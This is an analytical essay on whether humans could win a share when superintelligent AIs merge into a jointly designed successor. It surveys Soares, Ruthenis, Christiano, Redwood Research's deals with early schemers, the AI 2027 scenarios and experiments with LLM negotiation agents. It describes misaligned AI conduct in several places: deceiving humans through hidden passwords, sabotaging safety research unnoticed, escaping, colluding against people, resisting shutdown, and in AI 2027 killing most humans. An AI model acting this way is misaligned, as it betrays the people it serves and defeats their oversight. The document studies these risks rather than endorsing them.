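1. A party to a merger must be able to check what the successor will do. Soares gives the most detailed defence of this.
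2. Humans can't check it, which is Yudkowsky's reason.
3. Humans can't state their own values precisely enough for anyone to write them into the successor. Ruthenis and Soares both argue this.
4. The AIs gain nothing by adding another claimant, as Ruthenis argues.
5. Humans have no bargaining power that would last once superintelligences exist. All three writers more or less take this for granted.

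### Why a promise has to be readable

People often sign agreements that they can't fully check, so it isn't obvious that a party to a merger has to understand the successor. Soares's case depends on the AI's reasons for keeping its word. He imagines that someone has a paperclip AI locked in a box and offers to let it out in exchange for half the universe. (He thinks a real superintelligence would manipulate its way out, but he sets that aside.) Once free, the AI gets twice as many paperclips by breaking the promise. Soares allows that it might keep the promise anyway, because an agent that reasons well about its own choices may do better by being the kind of agent that others are willing to release. But that reason applies only if the person would have kept the box shut had the AI been going to cheat. If the person was only guessing, they would have opened the box either way, and keeping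 the promise gains the AI nothing.

Suppose an AI promises a person half the universe in return for its release. The person would release it with probability *q* if it were going to keep the promise, and with probability *r* if it were going to break it. An AI that keeps the promise expects *q* × ½ of the universe, and an AI that breaks it expects *r*, so keeping the promise is better for the AI only if *q* is more than twice *r*. Soares describes someone who squints at the code, decides that there's a 50 per cent chance of getting half the universe, and concludes that an expected quarter is better than waiting for the next AI. A treacherous AI would look the same to this person, so *q* equals *r* and the AI will cheat.

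Asking for less makes this easier. If the person wants only 1 per cent of the universe, *q* needs to be only about 1 per cent larger than *r*. Soares considers a request for a single star system, about 10<sup>−24</sup> of the resources within reach. He still expects the AI to refuse, because it could study its records of the negotiation and become sure, to within one part in 10<sup>24</sup>, that the person had not looked in the right place. That is like predicting 80 coin tosses in a row. Soares calls this a guess, and his argument is weakest here because it requires near-certainty about what a particular human might have noticed.

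An AI that would keep its word has a reason to make itself easy to read. Soares points out that an AI has an even stronger reason to look easy to read while planning to cheat. It could also be honest with only some partners. In his example, the AI has a password, "potato", in a part of its mind that humans can't understand. It cooperates with anyone who can read its mind well enough to find the password and cheats everyone else, so it would cooperate with other superintelligences and cheat humans. Soares isn't sure how much obscurity an AI would choose, since obscurity might also put off some of the partners it wants.

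### Letting tools do the checking

Humans might not need to understand the successor if they could verify a proof about it. A short computer program can check a mathematical proof that no person could follow, so the AIs could prove that their successor will respect human interests, and people could run the checker. Ruthenis suggests that the AIs themselves might use something similar, a cryptographic scheme that approves the new agent only if it has the values its builders claim. But people would have to write the statement to be proved, and make sure it describes the machine the AIs actually build, without relying on the AIs for either.

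Weaker AIs that people trust could also do some of the inspection, but they would be judging a design made by AIs more capable than they are. An aligned AI that was capable enough to do this reliably could take part in the merger itself.

The AIs could also make verification easier by ruling out any design that humans and their tools couldn't check. This might limit the successor, so they would do it only if they needed human consent. How well humans understand the successor therefore depends partly on what limits the AIs are willing to accept.

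Soares also argues that people who could check an unaligned AI's promises would hardly need to bargain with it, because they would know enough to build an aligned one. They could at least get much more than half the universe. They could keep the paperclip AI switched off unless it produced the code of a new AI that they could verify would spend 0.1 per cent of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what humans want. If it refused, they could store it and try another AI.

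### Writing human interests into the successor

A merged utility function needs a term for each party. Ruthenis expects superintelligences to work out how to write down their own values formally, even if these began as numbers in a neural network. He argues that humans could not do the same. People would be trying to play misaligned AIs against each other because they hadn't solved alignment, so they wouldn't know how to specify human values or recognise them in another agent's code.

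Soares illustrates the problem with a simpler case, in which people want only diamonds. They could tell the AI that a diamond is carbon atoms, each bonded to four others in a tetrahedral pattern, but this would still leave many details for the AI to guess. Goodness is harder to define. If people train the AI on examples they have labelled good or bad, they will label some bad things good because those things looked good. A clever AI would notice this and conclude that the label means "what humans would call good". Asking the AI to make humans wiser and then consult them again raises the same problem, because it would have to know which changes count as making a person wiser.

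These examples are convincing if humans want the whole successor to act on their values. But humans could ask for something simpler, such as control of the Earth and a fixed supply of energy. The agreement would then need to describe a border and a rule against interference, not everything people care about. Treaties already do this, although a superintelligence could find many ways to interfere that the drafters hadn't thought of. If the AIs have linear goals, a guaranteed share also works better than a small weight, which might get humans nothing.

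Yudkowsky's standard for alignment is much lower than a perfect statement of human values. He would accept an AI that can do something powerful enough to keep the world safe and has less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He doubts that people can achieve even this with current methods. But in a merger the AIs would do the engineering, and as Ruthenis says, any AI that had solved alignment for itself could give humans the solution. So the lack of a precise statement of human values keeps humans out of a merger only if no AI has a reason to help them write one.

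### Why an AI might want fewer parties

Ruthenis thinks no AI would have such a reason. Each new party takes a share of the resources, and by assumption none of these AIs cares about humans for their own sake. The AIs already have a deal that leaves humans out, so none of them has to win human support against the others. This weakens humans' bargaining position, as in the earlier example of A, B and H, where H's share fell from 8 units to half a unit when A and B could merge without its consent.

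He doesn't think this depends on the AIs reading each other's code. In his analogy, two industrial powers that hate each other are competing to colonise the land of a pre-industrial tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one power trap the other in return for protection. The offer is tempting, but the two powers meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe. Before the next meeting with the tribe, the favoured power uses the offer as a threat in its other disputes. The rival learns of it and makes a better offer, and the two powers reach a deal at the tribe's expense. Weaker parties lose out because they can't negotiate often enough to defend their interests.

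A commenter objected that this was bad history because colonial powers mostly raced and fought each other rather than cooperating, and local peoples took sides. The commenter claimed that the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and that the choice of allies probably mattered. When Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off, the commenter accepted that they generally didn't. Neither gave more than a few examples. The history suggests that rivalry among the strong can improve the terms the weak get, which is a reason to expect that a merger would worsen those terms by ending the rivalry.

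The same commenter's more basic objection was that Ruthenis had assumed the worst case. Some AIs would probably be partly aligned with humans. Fully misaligned AIs have nothing in common, but partly aligned ones share a concern for humanity and could form a coalition around it. The misaligned AIs would then form their own coalition, like the Axis powers. Ruthenis replied that many people did hold the view he had attacked, but conceded that he had not answered the best opposing argument.

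In a merger, a concern that all the AIs share has an advantage over their private goals. Suppose ten equally strong AIs each give 90 per cent of their concern to a private goal and 10 per cent to human welfare, and all these goals are linear. If they divide the resources equally and each spends its tenth on its private goal, each gets a utility of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If they spend everything on human welfare, each gets 0.1. All ten prefer the second deal, because the same resources serve all of them at once.

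This result is fragile, because with only eight such AIs, each would do better if they divided the resources. It also requires all ten to care about the same thing. If each AI had its own distorted idea of human welfare, they would have ten more private goals instead of a shared one. The coalition would include humans because its members cared about them, but humans still might not help set its terms.

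### Power that humans have at the start

Superintelligences don't exist yet, and humans own the computers they would run on and control the courts, the armies and the decisions about which AIs to run. A second commenter under Ruthenis's post argued that this control extends to how AIs spend their time. A company could run an AI as a service that receives a request, answers it and then forgets it. Such an AI might check a hospital patient's treatment one moment and the design of a building the next, without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching. It would have no opportunity to negotiate a merger. This is a good reason to use such designs where they are enough, but companies also want AIs that can work on long projects, which need memory.

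If AI developed slowly, AIs might also have time to become part of a human economy. A reader of Yudkowsky's list suggested that AIs would then develop under human laws, and that the habits of cooperation formed at each stage might last. The reply was that weak AIs would follow human rules because they would lose a fight, and would stop once they could win. If one of them found a technology that could kill all humans but not its AI rivals, it could use it and go on cooperating with them. If AIs found something like a legal system useful, they could negotiate a new one among themselves.

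Both sides of this exchange can be right about different periods. Humans would have bargaining power as long as the AIs needed something from them, but they would have to use that power before the AIs could take what they needed by force. They would also have to act together, because they would have little bargaining power if they couldn't stop one another from making separate deals. Soares doubts that one careful person would control the box. He expects "some idiotic bureaucratic process" to release the AI because a competitor is close behind, and he adds that the competitor's AI might offer the first AI a better deal than humans can. Yudkowsky likewise estimates that two years after the leading developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to.

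### Making peace pay

The most developed proposal for keeping human bargaining power is legal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AIs of roughly human ability should have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They chose these rights to protect humans, whether or not AIs have welfare of their own.

Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it, which may delete or retrain it. Salib and Goldstein model the result as another Prisoner's Dilemma, in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack. An attack by humans means shutting the AIs down or taking total control of them, and an attack by AIs means permanently disempowering humans. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Whatever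 the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. A court could enforce a contract for ordinary goods, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, every such trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and they can repeat it.

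| What happens | Current law | Contract rights and repeated trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| One side attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | over 5,000 each after 1,667 trades |

After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. Peace is then stable, but so is war, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein see the law as a way for each side to show the other that it intends to trade.

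The model does not account for future trades being worth less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that adding this would generally just mean that more trades were necessary, but that is true only if the loss of value is very slight. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance after each trade that trading will end for good, the expected total is 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, however long the two sides are prepared to continue, and attacking is better. Peace is better only if the chance is below 0.06 per cent. The model also requires that the last trade not be known in advance. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would plan to attack instead of making it, and so would have a reason to attack one trade earlier.

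Whether trade lasts depends on what humans can offer. Salib and Goldstein answer the worry that AIs will be better at everything by appealing to comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to hire someone less skilled than you if your own time is better spent on other work. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers and which has a limited supply of chips. It could maintain its own servers better than people can, but that would use chips it could use to find primes. It therefore has people do the maintenance, perhaps in exchange for a vaccine formula that takes it few resources to produce.

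They concede that this can fail. If the AI is short of energy, which humans also need, its incentive is to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". An AI that could attack with almost no losses, or that had no limits on what it could do for itself, would also have no reason to trade. The rights might even help an AI become that strong, so they would withdraw the rights from AIs that used their wealth to become more dangerous, and would not give AIs a right to improve or copy themselves. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs far more than people. In the example with A, B and H, the AIs would then lose more by seizing H's holdings, so H's share would rise.

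Evidence from human conflicts gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite a survey that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict, and an experiment in which Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In all these cases, though, the two sides had similar abilities.

The model treats all AIs as a single player, which Salib and Goldstein think may be realistic if the first very capable AI has many copies with the same goals. A merged successor would also be a single player. But a merger would bring closer the conditions under which they expect trade to fail, since the successor would have all its makers' resources and no rival. The rules they propose against AIs making themselves more dangerous could cover mergers, which would give humans a legal veto for as long as they could enforce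 it.

### Sharing a legal system

Hanson's hope that humans could retire safely among robots doesn't depend on humans having anything to sell. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* quotes his *Prefer Law To Values*, which argues that it matters more for robots to be law-abiding than to share human values. He reasons that robots that shared a legal system with humans couldn't easily rob them without weakening the rules that protect robots from each other. He therefore recommends helping present institutions survive into the age of AI.

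AIs have a further reason to protect weaker property owners. Today's most capable AIs will soon be obsolete, and an AI that helps rob humans helps establish a rule that its successors could apply to it. People of working age have a similar reason to respect the savings of the old.

If Dai is right that AIs able to merge would not need such laws, Hanson's programme would probably be futile. Merging also weakens the argument from obsolescence, because an AI whose goals are part of a successor, and of every later version of that successor, doesn't have to fear being robbed by the next generation. Dai also complained that even a comfortable retirement would waste almost everything humans might have done with the universe.

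His reply doesn't apply to AIs that can't merge, or to the period before they can. Glass's experiments and the others described earlier show AIs cooperating by reading short documents, which is far from a full merger. If merging turned out to be hard, many AIs would need some kind of law, and using the existing one would save them from having to agree on another. But if they could easily rewrite the law together, they would have no need to keep the parts that protect humans. Hanson's hope therefore depends on AIs finding it hard both to merge and to agree on new rules.

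### Bargaining with weaker AIs now

Humans have the most to offer AIs that are still too weak to take over. *Making deals with early schemers*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in June 2025, sets out how humans could bargain with such AIs. It uses "schemer" for an AI that has its own goals and behaves well only when this serves them. The post begins with a story set in 2028. A scheming AI called CoCo-Q knows that it can't take over, so it does most of its work as asked but sabotages safety research where nobody will notice. Its developer never finds out, and months later deploys a stronger misaligned AI, which takes over.

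CoCo-Q gains nothing from this unless the later AI shares its goals or chooses to reward it, and neither is likely. The post proposes paying such an AI to help humans instead. The AI could reveal that it is misaligned, stop its sabotage, point out security holes and explain how AIs might be colluding. In return, humans would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, since the law doesn't let an AI enforce a contract. Most of the money would stay invested until the world was stable and people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

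Suppose an early AI has a 1 per cent chance of controlling the future, humans have a 50 per cent chance and some later AI has the rest. The early AI's help would raise the humans' chance to 70 per cent, and they promise it 5 per cent of all resources in return. If they would keep the promise, its expected share from helping is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 per cent, against 1 per cent if it refuses. An AI that values resources linearly should therefore accept if it thinks humans are at least 30 per cent likely to keep the promise. Humans also gain, because their expected share rises from 50 per cent to 66.5 per cent.

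Redwood Research considers trust the main problem. An AI that admits to being misaligned has given humans valuable information, and by default it will not remember the negotiation. Humans could earn trust by paying promptly for small, verifiable services and by setting up the foundation in advance. But developers sometimes train AIs on invented facts, so an AI has reason to doubt that an offer is real.

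A follow-up, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, finds other obstacles just as important. The human negotiators might represent only a single company or research group, which can't commit the resources of future humanity. Humans also can't quickly verify an AI's promise not to take over, though they can verify its admission of past sabotage. The period when deals are useful could also be short. If AI improves very fast, a developer might go almost directly from fully controlling its AI, with no need to pay it, to facing one that 100 billion dollars wouldn't satisfy. The post recommends concentrating on deals that both sides can complete soon.

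It is also unclear whether present AIs have stable enough goals to bargain with. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that a deal in the usual sense needs someone who wants something and someone else who knows what that is. For simple deals, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* requires only that the AI behave better when it gets an offer and respond to whether humans keep their word. An AI could do this while acting on different goals in different situations. A merger would require much more, because the AI would have to know what it wanted the successor to do forever.

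### Whether an early deal would count later

The deals that Redwood Research describes would not by themselves give humans a place in a later merger. They give an AI a claim on a future that humans control. If the AI's help works, a merger that excludes humans becomes less likely. If it fails and other AIs take over, the foundation and its contracts will matter only as much as those AIs choose to honor them.

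To give humans standing, a deal would have to include an AI's promise to insist on a share for humans if it ever took part in a merger. An early AI is a poor choice for this, because more capable AIs that made no such promise will probably have replaced it by then. Even if the same AI did take part in a merger, its promise would have to carry over to the successor. When two companies merge, the law requires the new company to take on their debts, but two merging AIs could leave the promise to humans out of the successor's goals unless keeping it was already a goal of one of them.

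Humans have a better chance of getting a binding promise while it is uncertain who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) notes that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how the future will turn out. For example, if humans and an AI each had an even chance of ending up in control, both might like an agreement that the winner gives the loser a tenth of the resources, especially if the loser would gain more from that tenth than the winner would lose. Once the outcome was known, the winner would have no reason to sign such an agreement. Even if it had already signed, it would have no reason to hand over the resources unless the loser's earlier cooperation had really depended on the winner being trustworthy, which is Soares's condition.

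Early deals with AIs could matter most for what humans get in return. If an early AI explained how its goals had gone wrong and stopped sabotaging safety research, that could help people build an aligned AI, which could join a merger even if humans were not admitted as a party.

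## Humans represented by an aligned AI

An aligned AI could take part in a merger even if the other AIs refused to deal with people. It could read the other AIs' code and check the successor's design, and it might control enough computers, factories or weapons that the others would lose something by excluding it. The successor's utility function would then include a term for what the people it represents want, with whatever weight the aligned AI could bargain for. This is why AISafety.info suggests that one aligned AI among several might be enough for an acceptable outcome.

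In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether to expect one superintelligence or many, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, the winner has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be "our aligned advocates". Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity is safer with the large population.

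On average, people get the same share from one AI with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned as from a large population of AIs of which a tenth are aligned. Anyone who values resources linearly would be indifferent between the two. The large population is better if a secure tenth would cover most of what people want, above all survival. It has to be large because with ten AIs there is still a 35 per cent chance that none is aligned, and with three the chance is 73 per cent. These figures are probably too low, since they treat each AI's alignment as independent of the others', and companies that train their AIs in similar ways will probably succeed or fail together.

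Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that people could have influence as part of a coalition even if most AIs were misaligned, as small states do in international politics. They also warn that people could become casualties of long wars between AIs. A merger would remove that danger, but also the rivalry that makes a small ally useful. An aligned AI in a weak position would therefore need to get good terms before the others agreed among themselves.

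The aligned AI also has to survive until the talks begin. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first AI that can disable its rivals tries to do so, and a later AI survives only if its defences are ready in time. If an aligned AI arrived 60 days after a misaligned one and needed 3 days to prepare its defences, it would survive only if the misaligned AI took more than 63 days to prepare an attack. In one of their examples, the AIs probably arrive months apart, attacks and defences take days to prepare, and the chance that only one AI survives is at least 92 per cent.

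### The strategy-stealing assumption

The weight the aligned AI could get would depend on how well it competed with its rivals. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) proposed, as a simple starting point, that people with aligned AIs should end up with a share of influence over the long-run future about equal to their initial share of resources.

The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of "flexible" influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. For example, if a misaligned AI would get rich by making robots, an aligned AI could make the same robots and give its users the money.

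The name comes from game theory. In some symmetric two-player games, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy.

Christiano uses a symmetry argument by Jessica Taylor to quantify the assumption. If a misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 per cent, the people can be divided into 99 groups with 1 per cent each. If every group can compete as effectively as the AI, each of the 100 competitors can expect 1 per cent of the influence, so the people together can expect 99 per cent. Taylor's proofs cover only narrow classes of games, and one of them assumes that the coalition knows the other players' strategies beforehand, so the argument is suggestive but doesn't prove anything about the real world.

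The argument is much less useful to a minority. Christiano notes that a majority can copy a minority's strategies but not the reverse, because some strategies, such as preferring to work with those who share your values, depend on numbers. If aligned AIs held a tenth of all resources, the argument would give people a tenth at most, and less if the AIs holding the rest gained by working together. One aligned AI among several misaligned ones would be in this position.

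Rohin Shah, who edited the newsletter that reviewed Dai's 2019 post, commented that people would probably keep their 99 per cent if they had solved alignment and weren't fighting each other. He was less sure how the world would get into that situation. He usually worried about scenarios in which people failed to solve alignment and deployed the AIs anyway.

### Why people might get less than their share

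Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may know how to build smart AIs but not aligned ones. In several of the others, people would lose influence even if their AIs were aligned. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on the post, groups many of them under two headings: influence is easier to gather when pursuing some goals than others, and people want many things besides influence, including survival.

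Humans need food, air and a habitable planet to stay alive, but none of these matter to an AI that makes paperclips. A misaligned AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people rely on, and an aligned AI would have no equivalent threat in return. Christiano replies that the asymmetry might also work the other way, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure that could be more of a liability than an ecosystem. In an extreme case, an aligned AI could put people in storage and revive them later. Christiano thinks this would work and that most people would be very unhappy about it, but he is almost certain it won't be necessary.

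An opponent might be able to redirect an aligned AI without threatening anyone's life. If the AI's goal is to do whatever Paul wants, anyone who can change what Paul wants can redirect it. Christiano's defence is for people to talk to others only in tightly controlled settings, but he admits that they may be unwilling to do this.

People's dislike of risk would lower their share in the bargaining, because the more risk-averse side gets the worse deal. It could also slow them down beforehand, because an AI that doesn't care whether the world is destroyed can use productive but dangerous technologies that a cautious AI would avoid. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* adds that a small group has less reason to help prevent extinction, although it benefits just as much when larger groups do. Christiano doubts that recklessness would give an AI much advantage,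 because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident, but he acknowledges that technology could change this.

Christiano is less sure about threats. He imagines a world in which 99 per cent of the agents have one set of values and 1 per cent have another. The 1 per cent might be able to threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the 99 per cent couldn't copy that strategy. He has no strong view on how serious this problem is, but could imagine it being a big one.

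Human wishes are also hard to turn into plans. Christiano credits Dai with the point that misaligned AIs may have goals that are easier to state and reason about, so they could merge by pursuing an explicit compromise between their goals. Ninety-nine groups of people who knew only that they wanted flexible influence might not be able to do this. Christiano expects the damage to be limited, because merging can only improve efficiency so much and people already have reasonable ways to govern shared property. An aligned AI that joined a merger would have the same difficulty, since it might have no finished human utility function to contribute. It might do better to ask for a share of the resources that people could decide how to use later.

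Dai also saw a tension between obedience and competitiveness. Users make mistakes, and an AI that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than one that works out what its users really want and plans for that. Misaligned AIs would take advantage of the errors. People also can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand.

Christiano answered that he was imagining users who tell their AI to acquire influence they can use to get what they want, and to make sure they stay in control of it, rather than users who give it narrow orders, such as to start a car company. The AI's developers would train it to imitate or satisfy an even smarter AI, so its judgment of which resources are useful would reflect everything the misaligned AIs know.

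Dai objected that an AI that follows what its users would want on reflection might resist being switched off if it believed that, on reflection, they would want it to keep running. Christiano replied that people want to stay in control, and that the AI should respect this wish too, interpreting "control" as people would on reflection. This position is coherent, but it requires people to trust the AI's view of what they would conclude, and they would have little opportunity to check that view during a negotiation between superintelligences.

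Many people don't care much about the distant future. Suppose a misaligned AI has 1 per cent of the resources and spends all of it on gaining long-run influence, while people have 99 per cent and spend a tenth of it that way. The AI then spends 1 unit for every 9.9 that people spend, so it could end up with about 9 per cent of the influence. Christiano replies that this is a one-time advantage, and that the majority might win some of it back, for example by taxing savers. Dai called the reply "too glib". If people would wish on reflection that they had cared more about the future, even a one-time loss of influence could mean they lose much of the universe's potential value. Christiano shared this worry, and also worried that people would hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

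Christiano concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to reason with. That is easier to accept if humans start with 99 per cent of resources, because they could lose about eight percentage points and still have about 91 per cent. If humans started with 10 per cent and spent a tenth of it on long-run influence, while misaligned AIs spent all of their 90 per cent, humans would get about 1 per cent of that influence.

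### A stronger AI that settles for a quarter

Several of these disadvantages appear together in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the group that published *AI 2027*. Three AIs matter by December 2027. Elara-3 is American and aligned, and has far more computing power than the others. Deep-2 is China's leading AI and is misaligned. Agent-4 is a misaligned AI that escaped from an American company, and more than a dozen other countries now use it.

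Agent-4 and Deep-2 have access to conventional and biological weapons, but they estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, and they expect Elara-3 to leave them behind soon. When an attempt to provoke a wider war fails, they contact Elara-3 and propose a settlement. They care little about Earth, so they offer to let Elara-3 do as it sees fit with it if the three split the rest of the universe. They agree that Deep-2 will get 50 per cent of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 will get 25 per cent each. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is far stronger than any government that uses Agent-4. The three then design a new AI to enforce the deal.

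Elara-3's two rivals get three-quarters of space even though they would probably lose a war. The AI Futures Project gives two reasons. Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause, while its rivals don't mind them. Elara-3 is also as averse to risk as the people it represents, so it prefers a smaller share of the universe to the risk of losing everything. Its rivals expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing, and they value control of whole galaxies so much that they would risk destruction for it.

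If Elara-3 had cared only about space and valued it linearly, it wouldn't have accepted a quarter unless it thought its chance of winning was below 25 per cent. The deal is acceptable because people keep Earth and avoid a war. But Elara-3's concern for people also gives the other AIs their bargaining power, because they can endanger what it values most and it can't do the same to them.

The AI Futures Project names other handicaps that would affect an aligned AI before any talks began. It would avoid causing harm, even though harm is a useful tactic wherever attack is easier than defence. It would also ask people for permission before important actions, which would slow it down or rule some actions out. In the story, Agent-4 helps criminals so that governments will need its help against crime, which Elara-3 would not consider. On the other hand, an aligned AI that has to prove it is trustworthy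 has the advantage that its claim is true. It may also have more human support, and in the story American computing power allows Elara-3 to overtake its rivals.

The scenario's author guessed the 50–25–25 split rather than calculating it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, comments that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that there might have been a third world war. The scenario's author considers it just as plausible that the deal would fall through, and chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to model. The story is most useful as an example of how an AI could be both aligned and stronger than its rivals and still agree to give up most of the universe.

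### Whose interests the aligned AI carries

Elara-3 manages its quarter of space "in service of the United States and its allies". The AI Futures Project lists the closest allies as the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), plus Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Israel. These countries get limited votes on the committee that oversees the AI, but the committee's American members make most day-to-day decisions alone. Together with the United States, these countries have about a tenth of the world's population.

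The United States offers other countries computing power and access to Elara-3 if they let American auditors inspect their large datacentres, but it doesn't offer them seats on the committee. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4, which has told their leaders that its values extend to "the interests of all humans and all nations". China relies on Deep-2.

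After the three AIs make their deal, Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House, which accepts the deal. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments about a public arms-control treaty but don't mention the division of space. In the decades that follow, the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian regimes fall, having realised too late that Deep-2 and Agent-4 had betrayed them. Other countries join a world government led by the United States.

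Most people in these countries don't fare badly, and a basic income reaches the whole world by 2029. But they had no representative in the negotiation that divided the universe. Their share of what Elara-3 won depends on how much the Americans and their allies care about them and how the new world government treats them.

An aligned AI's weight in a merger would depend on its strength, not on how many people it served. If the same AI with the same computers served a single company, it could bargain for the same share of the universe, and the company's owners would decide how to use that share. Whether most people benefited from having one aligned AI in the merger would therefore depend on whom its makers built it to serve.

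### Representatives in name only

In the race ending of Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, the American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, are both misaligned, with somewhat different goals. They secretly agree to support each other's interests against the humans, though each seems to be a powerful representative of its own country's people. Each AI tells its government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and by 2029 both countries are heavily armed.

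The AIs then propose a peace in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The two governments believe its goal will be for America, China and everyone else to flourish. International monitors watch as America replaces the chips that run Agent-5. Consensus-1 is actually a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs.

Consensus-1 waits unusually long before it turns on people, because gathering more power makes it more likely to succeed. In the meantime, most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and most people conclude that its makers have solved alignment. In mid-2030, when people are getting in the way of its factories and solar panels, it releases biological weapons that kill most of them within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors. Robots keep scans of the victims' brains. By 2035, bioengineered creatures that resemble humans live on Earth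 and spend their days in something like an office, approving of everything they see, because this satisfies one of the drives the successor inherited.

The merger itself went as agreed. The successor gave weight to both parents' goals, but people got nothing because neither parent's goals included their welfare. If a country's AI is misaligned, its bargaining strength does not help the country's citizens. The AI may even harm them by using their trust to get their consent to the merger.

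The two stories end differently largely because they are based on different assumptions about alignment. Alignment is slightly easier in the 2026 scenario than in *AI 2027*, and the scenario's author reports being more optimistic about it than the rest of the AI Futures Project. Competition also plays a part, because having more companies at the frontier makes it more likely that at least one builds an aligned AI, but also that at least one builds a misaligned AI.

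### Experiments with agents that bargain for people

AI agents already bargain for people over ordinary goods. Experiments with these agents provide some evidence about how faithfully they represent people and how much a person's results depend on the agent's strength.

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then traded with a $100 budget in a marketplace on the company's chat system, without consulting the employee again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, one of which left an employee with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees exchanged the goods in person.

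Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

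People represented by the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is neutral, and Opus users rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices after Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction.

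*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a simulated market. Nine models bargained as both buyers and sellers over a sample of 100 real products, from electronics to houses, with five different budgets for the buyer. The study compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals between DeepSeek-R1 and a weaker model. Weak sellers earned about 9.5 per cent less on average, and 14 per cent less in the worst case. Weak buyers paid about 2 per cent more. Among models from the same family, larger ones generally got better deals.

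The buyers also bargained less hard when they had larger budgets. They tended to accept a price once it was within a generous budget, although Zhu and colleagues had told them to get the lowest price they could. An AI negotiating a merger might similarly accept the first offer that was good enough for the people it represented, and get them much less than it could have.

How well a model bargains can depend on which company made it as well as on its general ability. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer who knew more about demand than the seller negotiated a supply contract. The more capable models created more value and were better at avoiding loss-making contracts, which the weakest tier accepted in 19.2 per cent of negotiations and the strongest tier never accepted. But the split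 of the value depended more on which company had made the model than on how capable it was. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's. Alibaba's best model was highly capable, but it was the weakest seller against other companies' models and kept only 27 per cent of the value.

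Patience had the largest influence on the split, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation that the experiment's design could explain. This agrees with Rubinstein's theory that the side that minds delay less gets the better deal. Patience was a number in the agent's instructions, so users could set it freely, regardless of how much they actually minded delay.

Anthropic's finding that instructions made little difference may not hold outside a friendly market among colleagues. Liang and Xu describe an open competition with 182,812 negotiations, whose organisers identified prompting strategy as a central influence on the results. Liang and Xu also cite an experiment in which different people wrote instructions for the same model, and the results reflected and amplified the differences between those people.

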